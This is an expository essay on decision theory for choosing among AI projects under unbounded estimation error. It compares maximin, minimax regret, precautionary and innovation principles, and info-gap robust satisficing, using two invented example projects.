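# Choosing among AI projects when errors in estimated benefits and risks have no known bound

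## What does it mean to choose an AI project when errors have no known bound?

Choosing among AI projects is a problem of decision under uncertainty. A laboratory decides whether to train a more capable system, a funder decides which research to pay for, and a government decides whether to permit the work, delay it or forbid it. Each compares a project's estimated benefits and harms, but none can say how wrong those estimates might be. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, has several rules for this situation. The rules conflict, so it matters exactly what the decision-maker knows before applying one.

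At its simplest, the choice is between building an ambitious system, building a more limited one, and waiting, but real choices involve many more options. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development*, note that there are often infinitely many possible actions, so an analyst has to pick a few, each to represent a class of actions. They count both doing nothing and "relinquishment", a deliberate decision not to develop a technology at all, as options.

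Waiting can also be a mistake. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the errors a government could make in deciding whether to join a proposed treaty to halt work leading toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If the government wrongly refuses to sign and continues the work, it risks human extinction. If it wrongly halts, it gives up economic, military, political, scientific and medical benefits, and may fall behind countries that stay outside the treaty.

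### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that people use the word "risk" for situations that differ in kind. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) uses "risk" only for cases where people can list the possible outcomes and assign a probability to each, as with a fair die. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. John Maynard Keynes gave the example of the price of copper twenty years ahead. Under ignorance, the decision-maker can't even identify what kinds of harm might occur or how large they might be.

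The difference between risk and Knightian uncertainty is one of degree. An analyst who knows that a probability lies between 1.99% and 2% is, for practical purposes, dealing with risk, while one who knows only that it lies between 1% and 99% is close to pure Knightian uncertainty. Sunstein thinks that regulators rarely face the pure form, because they can usually at least set a range. But he doubts that anyone has grounds for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within fifty years is 10% or 60%. People who rely on past frequencies have no relevant record, and he can't see what others would base a number on.

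Some economists have denied that such uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event, since their choices imply one. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors' choices also imply probabilities, about cars, strangers and odd noises, but this doesn't show that the dogs never face uncertainty. His reply seems right as far as it goes, because a probability inferred from a decision needn't have been a good reason for making it.

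A single AI system can put its developers under Knightian uncertainty and ignorance at once, as Giacomo Zanotti, Daniele Chiffi and Viola Schiaffonati show in a chapter of Steffen (2025), *Bridging the Gap Between AI and Reality*. They split risk into hazard (the source of harm), exposure (the people and property in its way) and vulnerability (how easily those suffer damage). Engineers can estimate all three at least roughly for an earthquake, but often can't for a general-purpose AI system, which users can turn to tasks its makers never planned. Anyone can foresee that someone will trick a code-writing model into producing malicious software, but it is unclear how to estimate the probability of that before the model is in wide use. And since the uses are open-ended, nobody can list every misuse or everyone it would affect.

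Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, applies the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's finer classification of uncertainty to public policy on AI. Factual uncertainty concerns how things are, possibilistic uncertainty concerns what could happen at all, and structural uncertainty concerns where the decision problem begins and ends and which options belong in it. More facts may resolve the factual kind but not the others, and she concludes that nobody should expect time or new information to resolve the uncertainty over AI policy. Sunstein is more hopeful because he thinks problems of ignorance can become problems of uncertainty, and then problems of risk, as people learn. Both can be right, since experience with one system may settle a good deal about that system while its successor raises new possibilities.

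### A limit that nobody can state

Most of these distinctions concern probabilities, but the problem of unbounded errors concerns the estimates themselves. Suppose a developer estimates a project's harm at 30 in some unit. Uncertainty about that figure is unbounded when nobody knows the largest possible gap between 30 and the truth. The harm may well have a limit, but the developer doesn't know what it is. (Sunstein uses "unbounded" differently, to mean that a *probability* has no known range.)

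Two of Sunstein's examples show why it matters whether errors have a known bound. In the first, a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits could be anywhere from $150 million to $5 billion, with no probabilities assigned. The regulator should go ahead, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. The known limit on the error makes it possible to decide without probabilities. In the second, a new technology's costs could be anywhere from zero to $900 billion or much more, including human extinction, and its benefits have a similar spread. The same method gives no answer in this case.

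*Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (Ben-Haim, 2016) is an essay, first printed in 2012, by Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel. He argues that the worst case the laws of nature permit is too conservative to be a useful limit on error. A worst case helps only if the analyst can tell what is extreme but possible from what is impossible or negligible, and analysts may be unable to do this when a process is poorly understood or keeps changing. His examples are long-range climate models and the release of a new species into an ecosystem, and general-purpose AI fits the description at least as well.

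Some disasters are still less credible than others. A funder who can't say how much damage a coding assistant might do can still dismiss the possibility that it will shift the Moon's orbit. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose defence of precaution Sunstein discusses, similarly counts only realistic threats. Sunstein points out that calling an outcome unrealistic already gives it a very low probability, so someone who applies this test isn't wholly without probabilities. That concession seems acceptable, because a person can be sure that some events are negligible and still have no useful estimate of how likely the rest are.

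### Listing the states and striking out options

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) sets out the standard scheme of formal decision theory. A decision-maker chooses from a set C of available actions without knowing which state in a set S of "states of nature", the ways the world might turn out, is the true one. A function w(c, s) gives the value of taking action c when the state is s. Because she must specify S in advance, the theory covers "known unknowns" but not states that nobody thought to include.

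The first step is to eliminate dominated actions. Action d weakly dominates action c if w(d, s) is at least as great as w(c, s) in every state and strictly greater in at least one. Hardly anyone objects to this step, because choosing c would mean losing something in at least one state and gaining nothing in any other. Among the actions that remain, one does better in some states and another does better in others, so none is best in every state. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote in 1967 that situations with a best decision rule "are rare and uninteresting". There are several reasonable rules for choosing among the remaining actions. Some weight the states by probability. Others include maximin, which ranks actions by their worst outcome, and minimax regret, which ranks them by their greatest missed opportunity.

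Which actions look dominated depends on how long the list of states is. If the list is too short, a sound option can look dominated because the states in which it would do better are missing. Dominitz and Manski call the extreme form of this error "incredible certitude", a strong belief without a credible foundation. If the list is too long, nothing looks dominated, because there is always some far-fetched state in which the worse option does better. They call someone who throws away credible information in this way a "nihilist". They want a realistic list but admit that "realistic" is vague, and for AI that vagueness is most of the problem.

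### Two invented projects

A small example makes the position concrete. The numbers in it are inventions, in arbitrary units, and describe no real system.

| | Estimated benefit | Estimated harm | Nominal value | Error scale of benefit | Error scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A (ambitious) | 100 | 30 | 70 | 40 | 60 |
| Project B (limited) | 50 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Waiting | – | – | 0 (provisional) | – | – |

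A project's nominal value is its estimated benefit minus its estimated harm. A's nominal value is much higher than B's. The error scales show how uncertain each estimate is relative to the others. A's harm estimate is six times as uncertain as B's, and its benefit estimate is four times as uncertain.

A single number h, the horizon of uncertainty, then scales the possible errors in all the quantities together. It is zero or more, and nobody knows its size. At a given h, each quantity may differ from its estimate by up to h times its error scale, whatever values the others take, except that harm can't fall below zero. So the benefit of A lies between 100 − 40h and 100 + 40h, and its harm is at most 30 + 60h. At h = 0 the estimates are perfect. As h grows, each range widens without losing any values. A state far from the estimates therefore becomes possible only at a large h, which orders the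 possibilities without assigning them probabilities.

This structure comes from Ben-Haim's work. Slides from the Technion (2017) apply it to two engineering designs and the time each takes to recover from a load. The newer design has a better predicted recovery time but is more uncertain. The value of h is unknown, and there is no known worst case. Ben-Haim calls this kind of choice an "innovation dilemma" and also finds it in new immunisation programmes and genetically engineered seed. The choice between projects A and B is another example.

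| Horizon h | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 45 to 95 | 35 to 45 |
| 1 | −30 to 140 | 20 to 60 |

If the decision-maker knew that h was no more than 0.25, A would dominate B, because A's lowest possible value would equal B's highest. She would need no further rule to choose between the projects. At h = 1, A no longer dominates B. A might be worth 140, more than B could ever reach, or −30, which is worse than B and worse than building nothing. B still dominates waiting at h = 1, since it yields at least 20, but by h = 3 it could yield −20 and no longer dominates waiting. With no known limit on h, she can't rule out A, B or waiting. She could assume a limit of 0.25 and build A, but without evidence for that limit, this would be incredible certitude in Dominitz and Manski's sense.

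The scheme also partly accounts for ignorance. It can include a harm that nobody foresaw, without anyone having to name it, because it allows the actual harm to be larger than the estimate. It does not cover structural uncertainty. No value of h will reveal a fourth option that no one has considered, or show that building B makes it easier for somebody else to build A. The error scales are also estimates, and setting them at 60 and 10 assumes knowledge of how much less reliable one figure is than another.

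### One unit for benefit and harm

All of these calculations subtract harm from benefit, which assumes that both can be measured in the same unit. Barrett and Baum point out that most objective functions in decision analysis rely on this assumption, which puts lives saved and dollars spent on a single scale. That scale is very hard to set for advanced AI. Published values for preventing human extinction range from $600 trillion to infinity, and Barrett and Baum add that the value of solving society's problems with AI might be at least as large. An infinite value on either side would outweigh every finite value in the table. Sunstein asks only for a rough sense of how much worse one outcome is than another, and thinks regulators usually have this. He allows that they may lack it when they have to weigh a catastrophic loss from a pandemic against huge spending to control one.

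An analyst can try to avoid the common unit, but the alternatives help little here. One is to count only harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the general standard ISO 31000, under which risk includes opportunities, with the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers the probability and severity of harm, and gives priority to the safety standard for frontier AI. Counting only harm makes sense for making a given system safer, but as a way of choosing among projects it would nearly always favour waiting, unless waiting itself did harm. Barrett and Baum recommend another approach, which is to fix an objective such as avoiding catastrophe and look for the least costly way to reach it. But they count the forgone benefits of AI among the costs of relinquishment, and an analyst has to express those benefits in the same unit as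 the other costs. Keeping benefit and harm on separate scales doesn't settle the choice either, because A has more of both.

The ranking of A and B depends on how much weight harm gets relative to benefit. Suppose a critic accepts every estimate in the example but holds that a unit of harm should weigh as much as three units of benefit. A is then worth 100 − 90 = 10 and B is worth 50 − 30 = 20, so the ranking reverses even with h at zero. The ranking switches at a weight of 2.5, and above 5 both projects have negative value, so the critic would rather wait. Better forecasts wouldn't settle her disagreement with the developer, because they already agree on the facts. Nordström lists value uncertainty separately because knowing more about the world doesn't necessarily tell people how much they care about one thing compared with another. The figures for A and B give a unit of harm the same weight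 as a unit of benefit, and someone has to defend that choice on moral grounds before applying any rule for handling errors.

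## What do worst-case rules recommend when there is no worst case?

A decision-maker who has no probabilities can still ask how badly each option might turn out. The two best-known rules of this kind are maximin and minimax regret. The statistician Abraham Wald studied maximin in a book of 1950. For each action c, the decision-maker finds the state s in which the value w(c, s) is lowest, and then takes the action whose lowest value is highest:

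maximise over c in C: [ min over s in S of w(c, s) ]

Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and, as Dominitz and Manski recount, objected to the pessimism of looking only at the worst states. His alternative compares each action with the best one available in the same state. The shortfall is the action's regret, and minimax regret takes the action whose largest regret is smallest:

minimise over c in C: [ max over s in S of ( max over d in C of w(d, s) − w(c, s) ) ]

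Regret here means the value lost by choosing one project over a better one. If A is worth −30 in a state where B would have been worth 60, the regret of building A is 90.

The two rules can disagree, and nobody has proved that either is right. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compares several such rules by the axioms they satisfy.

### Maximin without a bound

Both rules compare projects by an extreme value over a set of states, so they work only if that extreme exists. In the example of projects A and B, A's worst value at a given h is 70 − 100h, because the benefit may fall short by 40h and the harm may exceed its estimate by 60h. B's worst value is 40 − 20h. If h has no known upper limit, both expressions can fall below any figure, so neither has a minimum. Maximin then can't rank A against B, even if the true errors are modest.

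Maximin favors waiting only because the example gives it a provisional value of exactly zero with no error scale, so its worst value is also zero. If the estimate for waiting can be off in proportion to h, even slightly, its worst value falls without limit like the others, and maximin cannot rank any of the three options.

Minimax regret doesn't favour waiting, even if waiting is certain to be worth zero, because all three options have unlimited regret. A's benefit has no known ceiling, so there is no limit to what the decision-maker might forgo by not building A.

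A has the better worst value when the errors are small, but B does once h is large enough, because A's worst value falls by 100 for each unit of h and B's falls by only 20. A decision-maker who chooses B as the safer project therefore has to assume something about how large the errors could be.

### The bound makes the decision

Suppose an analyst assumes an upper bound on h. Each project's worst value then occurs at that bound, and A's worst value, 70 − 100h, equals B's, 40 − 20h, when h = 0.375. Maximin recommends A if the bound is lower than this and B if it is higher. But if the bound is above 2, B's worst value is negative, and maximin recommends waiting if waiting is certain to yield zero.

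Two analysts could therefore accept every estimate and error scale in the example and still disagree about A, because one sets the bound at 0.3 and the other at 0.5. A's harm, estimated at 30, could reach 48 under the first bound and 60 under the second. Dominitz and Manski note that, in general, the chosen action can vary markedly with the set of states the analyst specifies, even when the options, values and rule stay the same.

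The decision-maker doesn't need to know the exact bound, which helps a little. She only needs to know which side of 0.375 it falls on, and credible evidence that errors could be larger than that would be enough for maximin to reject A. But if she has no such evidence either way, the choice of bound settles the matter and maximin adds nothing to it. (Ben-Haim's own method, info-gap decision theory, does without a posited bound, though critics call it a maximin rule in disguise.)

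### Minimax regret at the same bounds

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, gives a simple test for two options when neither dominates and their values vary independently. Write L for the lowest possible value of an option and U for its highest. The largest regret of choosing A is U_B − L_A, which occurs when B does as well as it can and A as badly as it can. The largest regret of choosing B is U_A − L_B. Minimax regret picks A if

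U_B − L_A < U_A − L_B

which rearranges to L_A + U_A > L_B + U_B. So the rule picks the option whose range has the higher midpoint.

Suppose for now that errors are symmetric, which requires allowing harm to fall below zero. The midpoint of each range is then the nominal value. At a bound of h = 1, A would range from −30 to 170 and B from 20 to 60. The largest regret is 60 + 30 = 90 for A and 170 − 20 = 150 for B. The difference of 60 is twice the difference in nominal value, and it is the same at every bound from 0.25 upwards. Below 0.25, A dominates B. So minimax regret picks A at every bound, the same choice an analyst would make by ignoring the errors.

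*Decision-Making Under Complete Uncertainty* (Atanasov, Mallmann-Trenn and Seven, 2025) studies someone who knows only a sample of past ratings for several products and picks the one with the highest average. When every product has the same number of ratings, the worst-case regret of this strategy shrinks as ratings accumulate, and no other strategy can make it shrink at a fundamentally faster rate. When the numbers differ, extra ratings for only one product can increase the worst-case regret. AI projects look more like the unequal case, since a limited system close to existing ones has a longer record than an ambitious one. The model also has a built-in bound, because ratings run on a fixed scale.

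The result for A and B depends on symmetry, which the example lacks because harm can't fall below zero. At h = 1, this limit lowers A's best value from 170 to 140 and the regret of choosing B from 150 to 120, but minimax regret still picks A. As the bound rises further, A's worst value falls by 100 for each unit of h while its best value rises by only 40, so the midpoint of A's range falls faster than B's. The midpoints are equal at h = 1.6, and above that bound minimax regret picks B.

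The table applies both rules with harm floored at zero and waiting fixed at exactly zero.

| Bound on h | Worst value: A / B / waiting | Maximin picks | Largest regret: A / B / waiting | Minimax regret picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 45 / 35 / 0 | A | 0 / 60 / 95 | A |
| 1 | −30 / 20 / 0 | B | 90 / 120 / 140 | A |
| 1.8 | −110 / 4 / 0 | B | 178 / 168 / 172 | B |
| 3 | −230 / −20 / 0 | Waiting | 310 / 240 / 220 | Waiting |

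As the assumed bound on errors rises, minimax regret recommends A, then B, then waiting. Maximin recommends the same sequence, but minimax regret switches from A to B at a much higher bound. The assumed bound therefore determines the choice under minimax regret too.

Linked errors can also change the answer, but only if they make the gap between A and B lopsided. Suppose again that harm could fall below zero, and that one common error moved both benefits together while another moved both harms. At h = 1 the largest regrets would shrink to 50 for A and 110 for B, but the difference would still be 60, so the rule would still recommend A. Now suppose that harm cannot fall below zero, and that A can beat its benefit estimate only by being more powerful than expected, so that its harm overshoots by at least as much relative to its error scale. A could still turn out both less beneficial and more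 harmful than estimated, so its worst value at h = 1 stays at −30. Its best value falls from 140 to 100, which it reaches by matching its benefit estimate and doing no harm. The largest regret of choosing B drops to 80, against 90 for A, so the rule recommends B. This kind of link seems plausible for AI, where the same capability often makes a system both more useful and more dangerous.

Under minimax regret, adding an option can also change the ranking of the others. Suppose we add a reckless project C to the example, worth anything from −500 to 150 at h = 1, with errors independent of the others. Its largest regret is 640, so the rule would never pick it. But because C could be worth 150, adding it raises A's largest regret from 90 to 180 and B's from 120 to 130, so the rule now picks B instead of A. This is a weakness for AI policy analysis because, as Barrett and Baum point out, an analyst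 has to select a few options to stand for infinitely many.

Manski shows that if a funder can divide her resources between projects, she should split them under minimax regret but still put everything into one project under maximin. The share going to B is (U_B − L_A) divided by the sum of the two projects' largest regrets. At h = 1 that is 90/210, or about 43%, which cuts the largest regret to about 51. The formula assumes that funding project A at 57% brings 57% of its benefit and 57% of its harm. That may be roughly right for a portfolio of small research grants, but it is hard to believe of a single powerful system, which could do all of its harm on a reduced budget.

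### Waiting has a worst case too

The value of waiting is uncertain, partly because a problem that the project would have solved may get worse in the meantime and partly because a rival may build something similar. The example already credits A with the benefits it would have brought, so subtracting them from the value of waiting would count them twice. They don't affect how waiting is assessed under maximin, where its worst value is zero however much A might have achieved. Minimax regret includes them, which is why the regret of waiting is 140 at h = 1.

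Suppose the value of waiting may differ from zero by up to k for each unit of h, so its worst value is −kh. If k is 10, both rules prefer waiting to B only when the bound on h is above 4. If waiting were certain to be worth zero, they would prefer it once the bound was above 2. If k is 20 or more, neither rule ever prefers waiting, because B's worst value falls by only 20 for each unit of h. Waiting therefore counts as the cautious choice only if its outcome is less uncertain than that of B, the more modest project.

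Rivals affect this number only to the extent that they respond to the laboratory's decision. If a rival will build a dangerous system whatever the laboratory does, and that system subtracts the same amount from the value of each option, the rankings don't change. If the rival builds it only because of the option the laboratory chose, the harm counts against that option, whether it was waiting, A or B.

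### Irreversible catastrophe

As Sunstein explains, the philosopher John Rawls defended maximin only for situations that meet three conditions. The chooser can't rely on any estimates of probability, he cares little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes he could hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would surely take the second, because it gives up at most $50 to remove any chance of being shot.

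Economists objected that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Such a person would refuse a 99.9999% chance of great wealth because of a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome, and would instead accept a 60% chance of a very bad one. Sunstein answers that the objection relies on probabilities that the chooser is assumed not to have. He accepts a version of it when people know that the probability of a terrible outcome is small, say between 0.02% and 0.05%, but don't know the exact figure. His answer seems right, and it means the case for maximin weakens once anyone can credibly call a catastrophe unlikely.

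Irreversibility strengthens Rawls's argument. A society that builds a limited system and regrets it may be able to build a more ambitious one later, but after extinction nobody would be left to correct the mistake. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a related argument in 1974 that needs no worst-case rule. Using the development of wilderness as their example, they showed that when a decision can't be undone and people expect to learn more, keeping the option open has a value of its own. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, counts this value among the losses from wrongly allowing a harmful activity.

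For AI, the condition about probabilities holds at least for the worst outcomes, and so does the condition about outcomes that people could hardly accept. The condition about small gains is doubtful. Sunstein thinks that eliminating the worst cases for AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Someone who expects little from AI beyond what existing systems provide could disagree, and Rawls's argument is much stronger for that person.

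Rawls's chooser can be sure of a minimum, but a laboratory that waits can be sure of one only if no one else can bring about the catastrophe. If a rival might destroy everything whichever option the laboratory picks, A, B and waiting have the same worst outcome, and maximin can't choose between them. The decision-maker may be able to ignore that state. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that if payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, ignoring those states no longer conflicts with the axioms that Milnor used to characterise maximin. Minimax regret doesn't require the decision-maker to ignore the state, because every option has zero regret when no choice would have helped.

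### What precaution costs

Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst case causes serious problems when it imposes high costs and risks, removes large benefits or even "miracles", or creates uncertain risks of its own.

In his argument about costs, a society faces many possible catastrophes, perhaps 10 or 1,000, none with a known probability. It also faces many extremely bad but not catastrophic hazards, some with a 90% chance of happening. It can remove any hazard at a high price. Under maximin, it must spend on the catastrophes first, and after paying to remove even one, it may have nothing left for the hazards that are almost certain to occur. The same problem arises with waiting. If an unquantified chance of disaster is enough reason to halt one AI project, it is enough reason to halt every other project with such a chance, and the combined losses from waiting could be very large even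 if each pause is tolerable.

A and B illustrate the objection about lost benefits. Suppose the analyst sets the bound at 0.4, just above the point where maximin switches. A could then be worth anything from 30 to 110, and B anything from 32 to 48. Maximin picks B, giving up 62 in the best case to gain 2 in the worst case. Sunstein gives a similar example, in which one option ranges from −5 to 10 and another from −6 to 15. He says maximin is attractive there only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters a great deal, as it would in a matter of life and death. The objection applies more strongly to waiting than to B, because waiting gives up the benefits of both projects.

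Sunstein says little about the risks that precautions create, but Kaivanto describes a real case. When governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, industry switched to other compounds, some of which proved toxic in animal tests. The replacements could also cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration and its health benefits in poorer countries. They also contributed to global warming without the offsetting cooling that CFCs produce by thinning the ozone layer. An analyst who examines the worst case of an activity therefore also has to examine the worst case of stopping it, though these harms don't show that the phase-out was a mistake. Examining both cases for AI makes maximin much less decisive, because the worst case of stopping may be just as hard to bound.

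Sunstein's own proposal is a rough cost–benefit test without probabilities. A regulator asks how much worse the worst case is under one option than under the other, and how much she loses by guarding against it. If the worst case is far worse and the loss is small, she should follow maximin. If the downsides are similar and one option has a much better upside, she should take that option. The test works well at a bound of 0.4, where it favours A. But at a bound of 3, A's worst value is 210 below B's and its best value is 140 above B's. Both differences are large, and Sunstein says that in such cases no simple rule is defensible and someone has to use judgement.

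He still favors caution. When people face a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability, and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable even if they turn out to be excessive. For a regulator, waiting means putting off regulation while developers keep building, so following his advice can mean making a laboratory delay its work. The advice is persuasive, but much less so when the protective measure could itself lead to a comparable catastrophe.

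### Counting both kinds of mistake

Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, argues that the weak forms of the precautionary principle and the innovation principle are compatible, although debate over AI policy often sets the two principles against each other. The weak precautionary principle, as governments stated it in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. European industry groups began promoting the innovation principle in 2013. Its weak form is that policymakers should fully assess how a proposed rule would affect innovation. On Kaivanto's reading, both principles require a regulator to consider the consequences of blocking a harmless technology and of allowing a harmful one.

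His model treats the regulator as someone reading a noisy signal of harm, who intervenes if the signal passes a threshold. The best threshold depends on a ratio:

(probability that the technology is harmless × extra cost of wrongly blocking it) ÷ (probability that it is harmful × extra cost of wrongly allowing it)

If the ratio is very small, the threshold is so low that almost any evidence would lead the regulator to block the technology, so she may as well show a red light at once. If the ratio is very large, almost no evidence would lead her to block it, and she can show a green light. In between, she shows amber, which means monitoring and waiting for more evidence. Red corresponds to the weak precautionary principle and green to the weak innovation principle. The two principles can't conflict in a given case because they apply at opposite ends of the same scale.

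The strong forms of the two principles conflict. One version of the precautionary principle would block any activity that carries a risk of significant damage until scientists show that the damage will not occur. The opposing principle would let innovation proceed unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Kaivanto argues that each principle treats one kind of loss as too great for any gain to offset, which amounts to treating that loss as infinitely large.

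The argument shows that a regulator can hold both principles without contradicting herself, but it doesn't settle what she should do about project A. The model needs probabilities and finite costs, and Kaivanto himself says that nobody can identify the costs for foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind most current AI products, because their possible uses are open-ended. If the signal can't distinguish harmful systems from harmless ones at all, the amber range disappears, and the regulator shows red whenever the ratio is below 1 and green whenever it is above. A small disagreement about costs can then reverse the decision. Kaivanto uses this to explain why opinion polarises when the public stops trusting the science.

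Minimax regret meets his main requirement, that the analyst count both mistakes, without using probabilities. At h = 1, the regret is up to 90 for wrongly building A, up to 120 for wrongly settling for B, and up to 140 for wrongly waiting. These figures still depend on the bound, but they include a loss for each mistake, whereas maximin would count no loss when a choice turned out to be needlessly cautious.

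Kaivanto also insists that the new hazards an intervention causes count against it, whether or not the intervention was justified. If halting a project lets a less careful rival take the lead, that harm counts against halting even when the project really was dangerous. But building affects rivals too. Kaivanto cites a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which teams racing to develop AI have an incentive to take fewer safety precautions to improve their chance of winning. Rivals can therefore be a reason to wait as well as a reason to build, because building A may push them to take more risks, while waiting may either relieve the pressure on them or leave development to the most reckless.

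## How does satisficing for robustness work?

Maximin and minimax regret don't work without a bound because both depend on how large the errors could be. A decision-maker who can't set a bound may still be able to say how good an outcome she needs. She can then look for an option that meets that requirement instead of the best option. The economist Herbert Simon introduced this idea in 1956 and called it "satisficing".

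Much of what people call optimising is satisficing. Ben-Haim (2016), in *Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps*, notes that engineers talk about the lightest or strongest design but build one that is light or strong enough for the specification. Elsewhere Ben-Haim gives the example of stockbrokers, who advertise that they maximise their clients' wealth but at the end of the year boast of having beaten other brokers. A firm's owner may say she wants the business to last as long as possible, then realise she would be content to be confident it would last another forty years.

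If the estimates were accurate, there would be little reason to settle for less than the best. An optimiser picks project A over project B because 70 is more than 40, whatever the size of the possible errors. For a satisficer who needs only 20, both estimates are high enough, so she can choose the project that would still meet her requirement after the larger error. This is called robust satisficing. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes it as the standard of rational choice where nobody can give meaningful probabilities, and argues that trying to maximise utility then may be self-deceptive.

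### Error sets without a largest member

Info-gap decision theory turns robust satisficing into a calculation. According to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, it grew out of work on the reliability of mechanical structures. An info-gap is the difference between what a person knows and what she would need to know to decide reliably. In *Info-Gap Economics*, Ben-Haim (2008) lists three ingredients: a model of the uncertainty, a model that gives the outcome of each choice in each state, and a requirement that the outcome must meet. For the two AI projects, the outcome is benefit minus harm.

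The uncertainty model is a family of sets, one for each horizon of uncertainty h. If b is A's true benefit and d its true harm, the sets for A are

U(h) = { (b, d) : |b − 100| ≤ 40h, |d − 30| ≤ 60h, d ≥ 0 }, for every h ≥ 0

The formula gives the same ranges for A as before. Each set contains all the smaller ones, and because h has no upper limit, there is no largest set.

The method is supposed to work without known bounds, but Ben-Haim allows limits that follow from the definition of a quantity. A probability, for instance, can't exceed 1, whatever the event. The condition d ≥ 0 is also a limit of this kind. Harm can't fall below zero because any harm a project prevents is counted as a benefit.

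Ben-Haim also uses ellipsoidal sets, which leave out the corners of a box, where every quantity errs by its maximum at once. Using them raises the robustness of both A and B but hardly changes the comparison between them. The point at which the choice switches, worked out below for boxes, moves only from 32.5 to about 32.7.

### Calculating robustness

The decision-maker now states a critical value Vc, the lowest net value she will accept. A project's robustness is the largest h at which every state in U(h) still gives her at least Vc:

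robustness(A, Vc) = max { h : [ min over U(h) of (b − d) ] ≥ Vc }

As before, A's lowest possible value at horizon h is 70 − 100h. Setting this equal to Vc and solving for h gives

robustness of A = (70 − Vc) / 100

B's lowest possible value is 40 − 20h, which gives

robustness of B = (40 − Vc) / 20

If either expression is negative, the robustness is zero, because the project would fall short even if the estimates were exactly right.

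Suppose the decision-maker needs a project worth at least 20. A's robustness is 0.5 and B's is 1.0, so she picks B. A would still be worth 20 if its benefit fell from 100 to 80 and its harm doubled from 30 to 60. B would still be worth 20 if its benefit fell from 50 to 40 and its harm doubled from 10 to 20. Those errors are only half the size of A's error scales but the full size of B's. If she needs 35 instead, A's robustness is 0.35 and B's is 0.25, so she picks A.

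The comparison depends on the error scales as much as on the estimates. If A's error scales were half as large, its robustness at a critical value of 20 would double to 1.0, equal to B's. An analyst who says that A is less robust therefore needs evidence that A's estimates are much less reliable than B's.

The decision-maker never had to state the largest possible error. She calculated how much error each project could tolerate, and Ben-Haim is clear that this doesn't measure how wrong the estimates really are. The true errors may exceed the robustness of both projects. Ben-Haim leaves the analyst to judge whether a given robustness is large enough to justify confidence. Critics doubt that robustness can support that judgement at all, because it is measured from an unreliable estimate.

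### The price of asking for more

Under any info-gap measure of robustness, a project has no robustness when the requirement equals its nominal value, meaning its value if every estimate is right. A's nominal value is 70, so if the requirement is also 70, the smallest unfavourable error would make A fall short. Ben-Haim calls this "zeroing" and concludes that when models may be badly wrong, the outcomes they predict are a poor basis for choosing between designs.

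The other result is that demanding a higher reward always reduces robustness. Each larger set contains the smaller ones, so the worst value can't improve as h grows, and a stricter requirement fails at a smaller error. Ben-Haim (2000), in *Robust Rationality and Decisions Under Severe Uncertainty*, proves that robustness falls strictly as the required reward rises, provided the reward varies smoothly enough with the uncertain quantities and the robustness is positive. He calls this a "gambler's theorem". The decision-maker gambles by giving up some security to demand a better outcome, and she has no odds to guide her.

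To gain 0.1 of robustness, she has to lower her requirement by 10 with project A but by only 2 with project B.

On a graph with the critical value on the horizontal axis and robustness on the vertical axis, each project is a straight line sloping down. A's line starts at a robustness of 0.7 when the critical value is zero and reaches zero robustness at a critical value of 70. B's line is steeper, starting at 2 and reaching zero at a critical value of 40. The lines cross at a critical value of 32.5, where both projects have a robustness of 0.375.

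| Critical value | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | More robust project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 2.00 | B |
| 20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | B |
| 32.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | Neither |
| 35 | 0.35 | 0.25 | A |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0 | A |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | Neither |

Maximin switched between A and B at the same h. A maximin analyst sets the largest error she will consider and picks the project with the best worst-case value. A robust satisficer instead sets the value she needs and picks the project that can tolerate the largest error and still deliver it.

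Someone using maximin and a robust satisficer can disagree even when they accept the same facts. Suppose both believe that h could be as large as 0.5. At that horizon A might be worth only 20 and B only 30, so the maximin user picks B. A robust satisficer who needs 35 picks A. A's worst case is worse, but B's would also leave her short of 35, and A guarantees 35 against a wider range of errors. Ben-Haim presents this kind of disagreement as evidence that the two methods differ. Her choice makes sense if she has to reach 35, but much less sense if she would only like to.

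### The innovation dilemma

Crossing lines represent the innovation dilemma, in which the more promising option is also less well understood. Ben-Haim proves, for a linear model of monetary policy, that the robustness curves of two policies cross if and only if the policy with the better estimated outcome is also more sensitive to error. A and B meet this condition because A has the higher nominal value but loses 100 for each unit of h, while B loses 20. If A lost less than 20, it would be more robust than B at every critical value below 70, and there would be no dilemma.

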